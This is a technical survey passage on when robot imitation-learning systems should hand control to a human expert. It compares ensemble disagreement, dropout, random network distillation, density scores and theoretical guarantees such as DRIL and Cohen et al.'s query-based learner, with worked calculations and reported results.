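Whether the gate fires depends on how its user sets the threshold. The variance at s = 3 is 0.012, above the 0.001 threshold that Menda and colleagues used for the pendulum, so the gate fires. With 20 times as many demonstrations in the same 21 states, the variance drops to 0.0006 and the gate no longer fires, although the error is still 3. More data about familiar states has therefore made a fixed threshold less safe. A threshold based on disagreement in the training states would shrink along with the variance, so the gate would still fire. But if the expert's actions contain no noise, all the lines are identical and neither threshold works.

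A correction from the expert doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the expert takes over once at s = 3, and the new example is added to the original 21. The fitted lines now average about 1.4 at s = 3, still far from 0. At s = 1, where they used to be right, they average about 0.4 instead of 1. The members still agree closely, because a straight line can't represent what the expert does.

This result comes from a calculation, not from observing a robot. Neural networks can represent the reversal, and their random starting weights usually make them disagree more outside the training data. Using flexible ensemble members and preserving some of their initial differences, for instance with random prior functions, makes a shared mistake less likely. It doesn't guarantee that any member will be close to the right action, or that the members will disagree by more than the threshold.

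### A misleading cue

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) shows that policies can also learn the wrong reason for an action. In its best-known example, the dashboard has a light that turns on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that sees the light can learn to brake when the light is on instead of when there is a pedestrian in the road. It imitates the recorded driving well, but when it drives alone, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may never start to brake.

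Suppose the recordings contain 50 braking maneuvers of 40 frames each, and the brake light turns on one frame after the driver brakes. The light then correctly indicates braking in 39 of every 40 braking frames. Random starting weights and bootstrap samples don't change this, so all the ensemble members may rely on the light. With a pedestrian ahead and the light off, they would all keep driving, and the variance of their actions would be close to zero.

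Cloned policies are known to rely on such cues. A whole ensemble would presumably rely on the same one, because its members are trained on data with the same correlation. But some members may give more weight to the pedestrian than others, which would produce at least some disagreement.

Removing the light from the input solves this problem, but only if someone knows that the light is the cause. Expert actions from the policy's own runs can also solve it, because they include frames in which the light is off and the expert brakes. Ordinary DAgger collects these frames, but a disagreement gate may not. The gate stores the expert's actions only when it fires, and it doesn't fire when the ensemble members all rely on the light and therefore agree.

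### A hazard the sensors don't show

If two states produce exactly the same observation, each ensemble member's action is the same in both (or its distribution of actions, for a diffusion policy), so the disagreement is the same too. This follows from the definition of a policy, but how often it matters depends on the robot's sensors.

A risk estimate based on the same observation has the same limitation. Suppose a robot moves opaque cups, one in 20 of which is full, and always spills the full ones. With enough data, the estimated risk would be 5% for every cup. A gate using that estimate could call the expert for every cup or for none, but it couldn't pick out the full ones.

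A force sensor in the wrist might distinguish a full cup from an empty one once the robot lifts it. Otherwise, the system has to detect the problem from its consequences. Li and colleagues' progress gate could fire after a spill if the camera showed the spill and the progress estimate dropped. They acknowledge that the gate is reactive, which limits its use where failures are dangerous or hard to reverse. It also detects that the robot is stuck only after a sustained lack of progress, so repeated failed grasps can go on for several seconds.

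### Actions at their limits

Many policies squash their output into a fixed range, often with tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. This can hide disagreement. Suppose that in an unfamiliar state the five members' outputs before squashing are 3, 3.5, 4, 5 and 6. Their variance is 1.16. After squashing, all five actions lie between 0.995 and 1, and their variance is about 0.000003. A gate that compares the actions would measure almost no disagreement, because all five are close to the maximum.

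This is also a calculation, and the similar finding in the report on models of atomic forces mentioned earlier came from outside robotics. The calculation assumes that the members' outputs have the same sign. If some are strongly positive and others strongly negative, squashing leaves them at opposite limits and the gate fires.

Measuring variance before squashing might help, but it can cause false alarms in familiar states. If the expert often uses full power, an output of 3 before squashing fits those demonstrations almost as well as an output of 6. Training therefore does little to bring the members' outputs closer together, and these may differ greatly before squashing even when every member proposes the correct action.

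### When takeovers make danger familiar

Ensemble disagreement warns of danger partly because experts tend to avoid dangerous states, so their demonstrations include few of them. Takeovers gradually make this warning less reliable, because each one adds expert actions from a state where the ensemble disagreed, and some of those states are close to failure. After several rounds of training, the data may contain many examples from the edge of a table or the moment before a collision.

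All the members train on these examples, so they disagree less in those situations, but their skill may not improve at the same rate. A few corrections may be enough to make flexible networks agree without teaching them to handle small variations of the same situation. If the takeovers started late, the members may also have learned how to recover from a mistake but not how to avoid it. The gate then gives the robot control in a dangerous state that used to trigger an expert takeover.

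This mechanism is an inference, and the pendulum experiments of Menda and colleagues offer some evidence against it. In them, the region where the gate let the learner act grew each round, and the learner could stabilize the pendulum from more and more states. But the expert was an exact formula, and the task had only two state variables.

One could check this directly by leaving some takeovers out of training and comparing the members' average action with the expert's in those states. If the members agree with one another but not with the expert, the threshold is too high for that region. The takeovers left out can't be used to improve the policy, and the check can only reveal problems in places where an expert has already taken over.

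## Do other novelty signals work better?

An ensemble takes several times as much computation as a single policy, and its members can agree in a state that none of them has learned to handle. Some alternatives estimate the same disagreement with less computation, while others measure novelty without using the policy's actions. Few experiments compare them with an ensemble under equal conditions, and no signal consistently performs best.

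### One network with random parts switched off

Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units, is the oldest of these alternatives. It is usually used to prevent overfitting during training, but if it stays on while the robot runs, the network can process the same input several times, and the spread of its proposed actions can replace the variance among ensemble members. The system then trains and stores only one network, although it still runs that network many times per decision.

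The spread of actions under dropout doesn't directly reflect how much data the network has learned from. Suppose the last layer adds up 100 contributions of 0.01 to produce an action of 1. Dropout removes each contribution with a probability of 5% and scales up the rest to keep the average at 1. The variance of the action is then (0.05/0.95) × 100 × 0.01², or about 0.0005. The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in this calculation, so training can change the variance only by changing the contributions. Doubling every contribution quadruples the variance, so a sharp turn can look more uncertain than a gentle one in an equally familiar state.

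In DropoutDAgger (Menda et al., 2017), the robot carries out the average of the learner's proposed actions if at least a fraction p of them lie within a distance τ of the expert's action. Otherwise the expert acts. This test covers both doubt and discrepancy, but like the discrepancy rule it needs the expert's action at every step. With DropoutDAgger on HalfCheetah, the learner and expert together scored as well as the expert alone. They scored lower with ordinary DAgger and with a gate that used only the discrepancy rule. The learner alone improved about as quickly under all three methods.

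*Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning* (Cui, Isele and colleagues, 2019) uses dropout to decide when a human driver should take over a simulated car. Its method, UAIL, samples 20 pairs of steering and throttle commands for each camera image. It scores each image by combining the spread of these samples with how much they have changed since the previous image, then adds up the scores over a short time window. The driver takes over when the total exceeds a threshold.

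Twelve people provided two hours of driving for each of three ways of collecting data: UAIL, switching control at random, and having the system disturb the car's heading. The rate of infractions, such as collisions and driving onto the curb, was 13.8% under UAIL and about 20% under each of the other two. After training, the UAIL policy succeeded in 61% of tests in an unfamiliar town, compared with 44% for random switching and 51% for the disturbances. The experiment did not compare UAIL with an ensemble.

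However, the signal responded only weakly to novelty. Cui and colleagues report an average median score of 0.82 in the unfamiliar town and 0.79 in the training town. In familiar weather and traffic in the training town, the median was 0.74 for following the road and 0.85 for turning right. The maneuver affected the score more than the town did, and a single threshold would be exceeded more easily on turns, so Cui and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each driving command.

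*DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) uses dropout to choose which states an expert should label, without any takeovers. The learner acts for a whole episode, and the expert then labels only the states where the learner's predictions varied most under dropout. In a car racing game, labeling 20% of the visited states this way produced a policy that could complete a lap in all ten training runs, while labeling a random 20% did so in two of five. On HalfCheetah, the method performed about as well as ordinary DAgger while using a tenth of the labels. But Haridas and colleagues also observed confident wrong predictions, which can keep the expert from labeling states where the learner is failing, so that the learner repeats its mistakes.

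Khanal and colleagues compared dropout with an ensemble most directly. EnsembleDAgger's final success rate was higher than DropoutDAgger's in seven of ten simulated settings, equal in one and lower in two. The difference never exceeded four percentage points and averaged 0.2. Diff-DAgger, which uses diffusion loss as its signal, outperformed the ensemble by an average of 3.5 points in the eight settings where it applied. These are success rates for the trained policies, so they don't show which gate missed fewer failures.

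### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) measures novelty without using the expert's actions. One network, the target, keeps its random starting weights and converts each state into a list of arbitrary numbers. A second network, the predictor, is trained to output the same numbers for the demonstrated states. The novelty score is the squared difference between the two outputs. It is usually larger in unfamiliar states because the predictor was not trained on them.

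If the demonstrations contain two routes around an obstacle, ensemble members can trigger a false alarm by choosing different sides. Random network distillation (RND) avoids this because it treats the state as familiar. It can also detect a new state when the policies all propose the maximum action and therefore agree. But if the policy averages the two routes and drives straight into the obstacle, RND gives no warning, because the state is familiar. It also gives no warning at bottlenecks that are familiar from the demonstrations.

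In theory, RND may contain little information that an ensemble lacks. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, studied it in the infinite-width limit that He and colleagues used for ensembles. In that limit, the RND error has the same form as the part of the ensemble formula that makes members disagree:

e(s) = e₀(s) − w(s) · e₀(S).

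Here e₀ is the difference between predictor and target before training, S is the set of demonstrated states, and w(s) contains the same weights as in the ensemble formula. Because e₀ is the difference between two independent random functions, its variance is twice that of either function. Half the expected squared error therefore equals the ensemble's variance in every state, if all the networks have the same design and inputs.

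The proof also suggests a way to reduce sampling error with little extra computation. In the infinite-width limit, the outputs of one network are independent even though they share its hidden layers, so an RND score averaged over K outputs is as precise as the variance of K + 1 ensemble members. A single predictor with 16 outputs would match an ensemble of 17 policies, which has half the sampling error of an ensemble of five.

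In a small numerical test, the two measures became closer as the networks became wider. Zanger and colleagues leave open how they compare in networks of ordinary width, which learn features during training. A policy may learn to ignore things that never affected the expert's actions, such as the color of a wall, whereas an RND predictor isn't trained to. RND might therefore detect a new hazard that the policies ignore, but it might also trigger a takeover when only the wall's color has changed.

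### Does RND reduce the expert's work?

Biré and colleagues compared RND-DAgger, which uses an RND gate, with EnsembleDAgger in their racing game and maze and on HalfCheetah, using programs as the experts. RND-DAgger returns control only after the novelty score has stayed below its threshold for a minimum number of consecutive steps, 30 in the racing game and five in the other tasks. Such a minimum takeover length would reduce switching with almost any signal, so they also tested EnsembleDAgger with it and, on HalfCheetah, RND-DAgger without it. The table gives averages over eight runs. Scores are success rates for the racing game and maze, and total reward for HalfCheetah.

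| Gate | Racing score | Racing switches | HalfCheetah score | HalfCheetah switches | Maze score | Maze switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger | 0.952 | 2,785 | 2,489 | 1,452 | 0.626 | 2,871 |
| RND-DAgger | 0.944 | 368 | 2,490 | 708 | 0.717 | 1,214 |
| EnsembleDAgger with minimum length | 0.935 | 77 | 2,502 | 315 | 0.707 | 2,034 |
| RND-DAgger without minimum length | not tested | not tested | 2,432 | 1,985 | not tested | not tested |

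In the standard versions, RND-DAgger scored about the same as EnsembleDAgger on two tasks and better in the maze, with far fewer switches on all three. Most of this advantage disappears when both methods have a minimum takeover length. EnsembleDAgger then switched less often than RND-DAgger on two of the three tasks and scored within one percentage point of it in the maze. RND-DAgger kept a clear advantage only in the maze, where it made 40% fewer switches. Without the minimum length, RND-DAgger switched more often on HalfCheetah than the standard EnsembleDAgger did.

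Few switches can also mean that the expert rarely gives control back. Biré and colleagues explain the 77 switches in the racing game this way, so the low count isn't evidence of a better gate.

The baseline also included EnsembleDAgger's discrepancy rule, which can trigger takeovers on its own. It may have been the only active rule on HalfCheetah, where the doubt factor was zero. That setting, taken literally, would make the expert act at every step, so Biré and colleagues presumably switched the doubt rule off. If so, the HalfCheetah results compare RND with the discrepancy rule and don't test ensemble disagreement.

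The discrepancy rule also adds to the measured expert time, because it requires expert actions while the learner is in control. In the maze, the expert had to supply an action at 16,173 steps with RND-DAgger and at 48,125 with EnsembleDAgger, even with the minimum takeover length. RND-DAgger saves expert time compared with the full EnsembleDAgger, but an ensemble without the discrepancy rule could save about as much.

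RND also needs tuning. On HalfCheetah, smaller random networks lowered the score from 2,490 to 2,167, and adding earlier states to the input lowered it to 2,172.

### How typical is the observation?

A density score estimates how likely an observation would be in a successful run. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested nine scores on diffusion and flow-matching policies as part of FAIL-Detect, the framework they present in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* Their density score, logpZO, was the most consistent.

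Another novelty signal uses a flow-matching model that learns to convert observations from successful runs into random noise. The score is the squared length of the model's output. For a list of 100 standard normal random numbers, the squared length averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14, so a familiar observation made up of 100 numbers should score near 100. If a new one scores 200, it is about seven standard deviations above the average, and the model has probably never trained on anything similar. Since the score doesn't use the policy's actions, it can be high even when every member of an ensemble would agree.

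Xu and colleagues tested the scores on four simulated tasks, with and without a camera that moved 10 centimeters during the run. They measured accuracy in two ways, for a total of 16 comparisons. The density score ranked in the top three in 11 of them, and RND did in 10. On one task, the density score took 0.04 seconds per step, while STAC, which samples 256 plans, took 1.45 seconds.

Xu and colleagues left an ensemble out of their baselines because of the computation it requires and because RND had done better than ensembles in earlier work. Their results therefore don't show that density scores are better than disagreement. In the direct comparison by Römer and colleagues, disagreement was more accurate on average.

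The main weakness of density scores is that they can flag unusual observations that don't affect the task. On real robot arms, Xu and colleagues changed the starting conditions, for instance by crumpling the towel the robot had to fold or replacing a white or gray towel with a green one. With thresholds set only from runs under the original conditions, most scores became less accurate, and some flagged nearly every successful run. This is one reason to combine novelty with a signal from the policy itself, as *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* does with RND and action entropy.

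Results for simpler distance scores conflict. One such score is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average of the training features, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for correlations. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) recommends it as a default because it is easy to implement and needs no extra training, but in *Rewind-IL* (2026) it caused far too many false alarms. The results may differ because the two papers apply it to different features. *VLA-FAIL* takes them from the policy's last layer, where the network may already have discarded details that don't affect its actions, while *Rewind-IL* takes them from the observation encoder.

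The best-performing score in *Rewind-IL* measures how consistent a policy's planned actions are with one another. Its balanced accuracy averaged 0.95, compared with 0.78 for an RND score from FAIL-Detect. But STAC, which also compares successive plans, came last in tests by Römer and colleagues, so a ranking from one set of tasks may not hold on another.

### Several plans from one policy

*WISER-RL* (Wong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) bases takeovers on what it calls action disagreement, but measures it among eight plans from a single diffusion policy. Once the takeover gate fires, a GPT model acts as the expert and controls the robot for the rest of the episode. The gate calculates the similarity of two plans at a distance d as exp(−d²/(2h²)), where h sets how far apart plans can be and still count as similar. Similarity is 1 for identical plans and close to 0 for very different ones. The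 gate's score is one minus the average similarity over all pairs, smoothed over time. Its threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.8 during training.

Wong and colleagues prove that the expected score, before smoothing, depends only on the entropy of a slightly blurred version of the policy's action distribution. It is zero only if the policy always produces the same plan. If a policy has learned k equally likely routes that are far apart, two plans follow the same route with probability 1/k, so the score is about 1 − 1/k. That is 0.5 for two routes, 0.67 for three and 0.83 for six. With six routes, the gate would call the expert even at its highest threshold, no matter how many demonstrations covered the state.

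A policy can also produce the same wrong plan every time in an unfamiliar state, which gives a score of zero. A second policy with different starting weights might produce a different plan, but sampling more plans from the first would not show this. An ensemble's total variance is the average variance within each policy plus the variance between the policies' means. Sampling from one policy estimates only that policy's own variance, while a disagreement trigger is based on the variance between means. Coherent Moment Propagation can estimate variation between possible policies from a single policy because it varies the weights of the last layer.

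The spread within one policy can still be a useful warning, since a policy with too little data often produces scattered plans. In four groups of simulated tasks, a randomly chosen failing episode had a higher peak score than a randomly chosen successful one 79% to 97% of the time. This may be partly because failing episodes usually last longer and so have more chances of a high score. The gate also flagged some successful episodes when the policy became unsure near the end. *WISER-RL* has no ensemble gate among its baselines, but Römer and colleagues found that disagreement between two policies tracked failure rates better than the spread within one.

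### Is a simple confidence score enough?

Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) conclude in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* that the choice of signal often matters little. Their main task is to recognize a person's activity from recorded sensor data, such as video from a body-worn camera. A network assigns a probability to each possible activity, and the robot acts on the most likely one if an uncertainty score is low enough. Otherwise it falls back on a safer behavior.

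One study compared seven scores on three datasets. Four simple scores came directly from the network's probabilities, two used 30 runs with dropout, and one used an ensemble of three networks. On a dataset with seven activities, where the network was right 63.5% of the time, the rank correlation between score and error was 0.30 for the ensemble, 0.29 for the simple scores, and 0.26 and 0.28 for dropout. When the thresholds were set so that each score let the robot act equally often, the other scores led to the same decision as the simple entropy score in about 98% to 99.5% of cases. The threshold mattered much more than the choice of score. Acting on only the 10% most confident predictions reduced the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%.

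The scores became reliable only once the network was accurate enough. Gaus and colleagues trained it on 5% to 70% of the data and found that the scores began to rank errors consistently at an accuracy of about 33%, 58% or 70%, depending on the dataset. If the same is true of robot policies, uncertainty scores are least reliable early in training, when the robot most needs an expert.

The results apply only partly to continuous control, because EnsembleDAgger's members have no simple confidence score that could replace disagreement. The study also didn't test disagreement between ensemble members on its own. Its ensemble score was the entropy of the networks' average prediction, which includes ambiguity that all the networks share.

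The recordings were also fixed, so a wrong answer didn't lead to less familiar inputs later, as a wrong action does on a robot. Gaus and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to tasks where errors compound or to continuous adjustment of autonomy. They also tested a simulated robot that had to pass through a gap by going left, straight or right. Four scores led to similar collision rates when the robot acted on its own equally often under each. But the ensemble was not one of the four, and each episode involved only one choice.

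Gaus and colleagues' test with activities missing from the training data is closer to what a novelty gate has to do. The entropy score was higher for an unseen activity than for a familiar one 35%, 49% and 42% of the time on the three datasets, where chance is 50%. On the dataset with seven activities, the network gave its top answer a higher average probability for unseen activities (74%) than for familiar ones (66%). A simple confidence score can therefore be good enough for ranking errors in familiar situations and still fail to detect new ones. The study gives no figures for the ensemble on this test, so it doesn't show whether disagreement would have detected the unseen activities.

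## What can be proved about asking when policies disagree?

Suppose every member of an ensemble turns left in a state that no demonstration covers. Because they agree, the robot doesn't ask the expert to take over, and it makes a mistake if the expert would have turned right. The demonstrations would be the same whichever way the expert turns there, so training on them would produce the same ensemble. Any guarantee that the robot will ask before such a mistake therefore needs a further assumption about the ensemble or the expert.

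### Penalizing disagreement during training

Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, use disagreement without calling an expert. Their method, DRIL, trains an ensemble on bootstrap samples of the demonstrations. It then trains a separate learner by reinforcement learning, in which the learner practices the task and adjusts its behavior to lower a cost. The cost of action a in state s is the variance of the probabilities that the M members give that action:

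C(s, a) = (1/M) Σₘ (πₘ(a|s) − π̄(a|s))²,

where π̄ is the members' average. If five members give a left turn probabilities of 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, turning left costs 0.24. The learner minimizes the sum of two terms. One is its copying error, the average distance between its action probabilities and the expert's in the states the expert visits. The other is the average of C in the states the learner itself visits, which pushes it back toward familiar states.

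The copying term matters because disagreement doesn't reveal every failure. In one of the paper's examples, the expert moves along a chain of states toward a goal but steps back 10% of the time at one point. A learner that always steps back there would alternate forever between two familiar states. With enough demonstrations, the ensemble members would agree in both states, so a disagreement gate wouldn't trigger a takeover.

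For tasks with a finite list of actions, Brantley and colleagues prove that

J(π̂) ≤ J(π\*) + 3uκεT,

where π̂ is the trained learner and J, u and T have the same meaning as in DAgger's guarantee. They assume that the expert's policy is among those the learner could represent, and that training always gets within ε of the lowest possible cost. The coefficient κ depends on how one divides the states into a set U and the rest. For each set U, let

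- r(U) be the largest ratio, for any state in U, between how often some policy could visit it and how often the expert does;
- v(U) be the smallest variance that the members have for any action in any state outside U.

Then κ is the lowest value of r(U)/v(U) over all possible sets. Nobody has to know the best set to run the method.

The proof bounds the learner's error separately inside and outside U. Inside U, the learner visits each state at most r(U) times as often as the expert does, so its error there is at most r(U) times its copying error. Outside U, the proof assumes that the learner is always wrong, but each step there adds at least v(U) to the training cost, so a learner with a low total cost can't spend much time there. Together, these limits keep the learner's error rate below κ times its training cost. The expert's own policy would have a training cost of at most 2ε, so training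 reaches a cost of 3ε or less. The argument behind DAgger's guarantee then supplies the factor uT.

The coefficient κ is small if the expert often visits every state in U and the members disagree strongly everywhere else. In the paper's three-state example, the expert never enters one state, and the members' probabilities there are random draws between 0 and 1. Their variance is about 1/12, so κ is at most about 12. Suppose the task has 500 steps and u is 1. A cloned policy that takes the wrong first action half the time, and only wrong actions after that mistake, has an average copying error of 0.001. Its expected extra cost is 250, while the DRIL bound with the same ε is 18.

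But κ can also be infinite. Suppose the members agree in one reachable state that the expert never visits. Including this state in U makes r(U) infinite, and leaving it out makes v(U) zero. Disagreement about some actions may not keep κ finite, because v(U) is a minimum over actions. If some members turn left and others right, but all give braking zero probability, the variance for braking is zero. The theorem thus assumes that members disagree in unfamiliar states without explaining why. In the three-state example, they disagree because they are draws from a posterior, which trained networks only approximate.

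The version that works best in practice also differs from the one in the proof. It replaces the variance with a cost of 1 if the variance is above the 98th percentile of its values on the demonstrations, and −1 otherwise. With three demonstrations of the video game Breakout, this version scored 287, compared with 71 for the raw variance and 3 for behavior cloning. Brantley and colleagues suggest that the raw cost, which is never negative, may lead the learner to end the game early.

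### What a takeover gate would need

The same proof suggests a bound for a gate, although Brantley and colleagues don't derive one. Suppose the gate fires whenever the variance exceeds a threshold χ that is below v(U). The expert then acts in every state outside U, so the robot can make mistakes only inside U. The extra cost is at most u × r(U) × ε × T, without the division by v(U).

This holds only if r(U) describes the states that the learner and expert reach together and χ stays below v(U) after every round of retraining. As with DAgger's guarantee, the expert must also be able to recover from the learner's mistakes.

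Continuous actions need a different measure of error. The proof uses total variation distance, which is 1 for any two policies that always output different actions, so a motor torque of 0.401 instead of 0.400 would count as a complete failure to copy the expert. A useful theorem would have to allow small errors and assume that they have small effects.

This bound also doesn't limit the expert's work, since a gate that always calls the expert satisfies it. The original proof does limit part of the workload. In that proof, the variance for the expert's actions averages at most 2ε over the states the expert visits, so at most a fraction 2ε/χ of these states can have a variance above χ. With ε = 0.001 and χ = 0.05, that fraction is 4%. How long the expert spends outside U depends on the task.

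### A test with camera images

Petrazzini and Antonelo tested DRIL in CarRacing, a standard simulated driving task in which the learner drives from camera images using continuous actions. The theorem doesn't cover this setting, but the test shows whether the signal is still useful there. One expert's commands often exceeded the valid range, so the system clipped them, while the other expert's commands always stayed within the range. The table gives average scores over 100 tracks, and a score of 900 counts as solving the task.

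| Demonstrations | Best cloned policy | Best DRIL checkpoint | Same learner after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, clipped expert | 216 | 348 | 143 |
| 20, clipped expert | 758 | 802 | 218 |
| 1, bounded expert | 161 | 341 | 184 |
| 20, bounded expert | 794 | 738 | 267 |

With one demonstration, the best checkpoint improved on cloning by 61% and 112%. But Petrazzini and Antonelo chose these checkpoints using the game's true score, which the method isn't supposed to need. After full training, the learner performed worse than the best cloned policy in three of the four cases. Larger ensembles, wider networks and changes to the reward didn't prevent the decline, and its cause is still unknown. Each setting had only one training run.

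The disagreement signal was least useful for learners whose actions always stayed within the valid range. The score was often below its threshold even when the car was driving badly or was off the track, so the learner received almost the same reward whatever it did. In those cases, a gate with this score and threshold would have left the learner in control.

A low disagreement score off the track doesn't prove that the members agreed there, because gentle actions also lower the score. DRIL trains the learner to seek out states with low scores, which may include states where the members agree on a wrong action. A gate doesn't train the learner this way, so its signal might be more reliable.

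### Acting on the lowest probability

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) prove guarantees for a learner that asks the expert. The learner starts with a list of possible models of the expert, each with a prior weight. Whenever the expert acts, the learner uses Bayes' rule to raise the weights of the models that gave that action a high probability and lower the weights of the others.

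At each step, only the leading models count. A model is leading if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. (This α is unrelated to ThriftyDAgger's budget.) With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and an α of 0.15, only the first two models are leading.

The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the learner asks the expert to choose the action. For example, suppose two leading models give two actions probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). The lowest values are 0.6 for the first action and 0.1 for the second, so the learner asks with probability 0.3.

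Suppose that the first model is correct and the second action is dangerous. The learner takes the dangerous action itself 10% of the time, and the expert takes it another 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.1). The dangerous action is therefore taken 13% of the time, compared with 10% if the expert always acted. A learner that averaged the two models would take the dangerous action 25% of the time. If both models gave the probabilities (0.5, 0.5), the learner would never ask, so an expert with two equally good routes would cause no false alarms.

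### How much the learner asks and what it can cause

The guarantees hold if the true expert is one of the models, with some prior weight w. Unlike earlier theory, they don't require the task to restart, and the expert's behavior may depend on everything that has happened so far.

If the true model starts with weight w, it stays among the leading models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The reciprocal of its weight starts at 1/w and never increases in expectation, so the probability that the weight ever falls below α is at most α/w.

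For the amount of asking, let θₜ be the probability of asking at step t and |A| the number of actions. Then

E[Σₜ θₜ³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

The learner asks only when leading models disagree, so the expert's answer is evidence against some of them. The leading models' squared errors therefore have a finite expected total. The learner sees an answer only with probability θₜ, which adds a third factor, so the expected sum of θₜ³ is finite. This bound allows the learner to keep asking forever, but less and less often. For example, θₜ = 1/√t is compatible with the bound and gives about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

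The third guarantee concerns bad events. While the true model is leading, the learner's own probability of taking an action never exceeds the expert's. Asking adds at most θₜ times the expert's probability, so each step multiplies the probability of any course of events by at most 1 + θₜ. Suppose an event within t steps would have probability p if the expert always acted. Let q be the probability that it happens under the learner while the true model stays leading, and let s be the limit on asking above. Cohen and colleagues show that

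q ≤ p × exp((t²s/q)^(1/3)).

As p approaches zero, so does q, and if p is zero, q is too. This result also assumes that the expert and the surroundings respond in the same way regardless of who chose the earlier actions. People may respond differently, as did the operator who exaggerated commands to trigger EnsembleDAgger's gate.

These bounds are far too loose for planning. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, there is a 1% chance that the true model drops out and the guarantee on bad events no longer applies. The limit s is then about 5 × 10¹⁵. For an event within 100 steps, the bound on q is below 1 only if p is less than 1 in 10^(1.58 million). Reducing the 1% chance to 0.1% would multiply s by 1,000.

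The learner can do much better than its bounds guarantee. In a simulated travel agency, it chose restaurants for three clients using 531,441 models of the expert, one of them exactly right. It queried the expert roughly 487 times in 32,768 steps, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit in 20 runs. The theoretical limit for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all models start with equal weights.

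### Objections and replies

Cohen also presented the result in a 2021 forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied with a difficult case. Suppose there are N decisions and N equally likely models, one of which is correct. At one unknown decision, all the wrong models recommend the same catastrophic action. At each of the other decisions, a single wrong model recommends against the correct action. The learner sees one model disagree with all the rest at every decision, so it can't tell the decisions apart and has to ask N times. The number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w, and Christiano expected w to be astronomically small for a model of a real person.

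Cohen agreed with the conclusion and noted that the proven bound was even worse, but considered the scenario unrealistic because, in practice, ordinary observations should rule out large groups of wrong models at once. The number of questions would then at first grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. Christiano answered that the safety case would then depend on this step, which the theorem doesn't include. Cohen agreed that the step was worth formalizing but thought this might be hard.

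Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, sketched a better bound for experts who always act the same way in the same situation. If harmful models have a total prior weight of at most h, the learner needs roughly log(1/h) + h/w questions. Christiano accepted this bound for such experts but thought h/w could be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

Evan Hubinger first objected that the paper assumed the problem away, then withdrew that objection after others explained that the Bayesian updating represents the training process. Hubinger still objected that real training finds one network by local search rather than tracking many models, and that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike. Kosoy suggested that random starting weights or added noise might produce something like a set of leading models, but neither had a proof.

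### A handful of trained networks

Cohen and colleagues say the main weaknesses include the need for a true model and the need to estimate w to choose α. Five trained networks may not include anything close to the expert, and without a true model the learner can settle permanently on a wrong one.

Suppose the expert goes left half the time, and the learner has only two models, which assign left probabilities of 60% and 40%. With equal prior weights and α = 0.0001, the learner at first asks 20% of the time. The answers favor each model equally often, but chance eventually pushes one model's weight below the threshold, after 529 answers on average. Only one leading model then remains. Its probabilities add up to 1, so the learner never asks again and keeps going left too often or too rarely.

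The limit on bad events holds without a true model if, for every action at every step, at least one leading model gives that action no more probability than the expert does. An ensemble of five networks might meet this condition in many states, but it fails if all five overestimate how often the expert would drive fast on a wet floor. The limit on asking still requires a true model, because it depends on that model gaining weight as wrong ones lose it.

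Lavington, Vaswani and Schmidt (2022) make similar assumptions in *Improved Policy Optimization for Online Imitation Learning*. They prove that if the policy class contains the expert and the loss is suitably curved, DAgger's total excess loss stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts.

Neither DRIL's theorem nor that of Cohen and colleagues covers EnsembleDAgger or ThriftyDAgger as they are run in practice. Cohen and colleagues list EnsembleDAgger with experimental work rather than formal results. Each member of EnsembleDAgger's ensemble outputs a single continuous action. If two members differ even slightly, no action has a positive probability under both, so a learner that followed the lowest-probability rule would always ask the expert. EnsembleDAgger instead executes the average of its members' actions.

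ThriftyDAgger also averages its members' actions. It sets its novelty threshold to fit a budget, so the novelty gate can leave the robot in control in some unfamiliar states even if the members disagree there. A proof would have to bound how often the robot enters such states, or show that they trigger the risk alarm.
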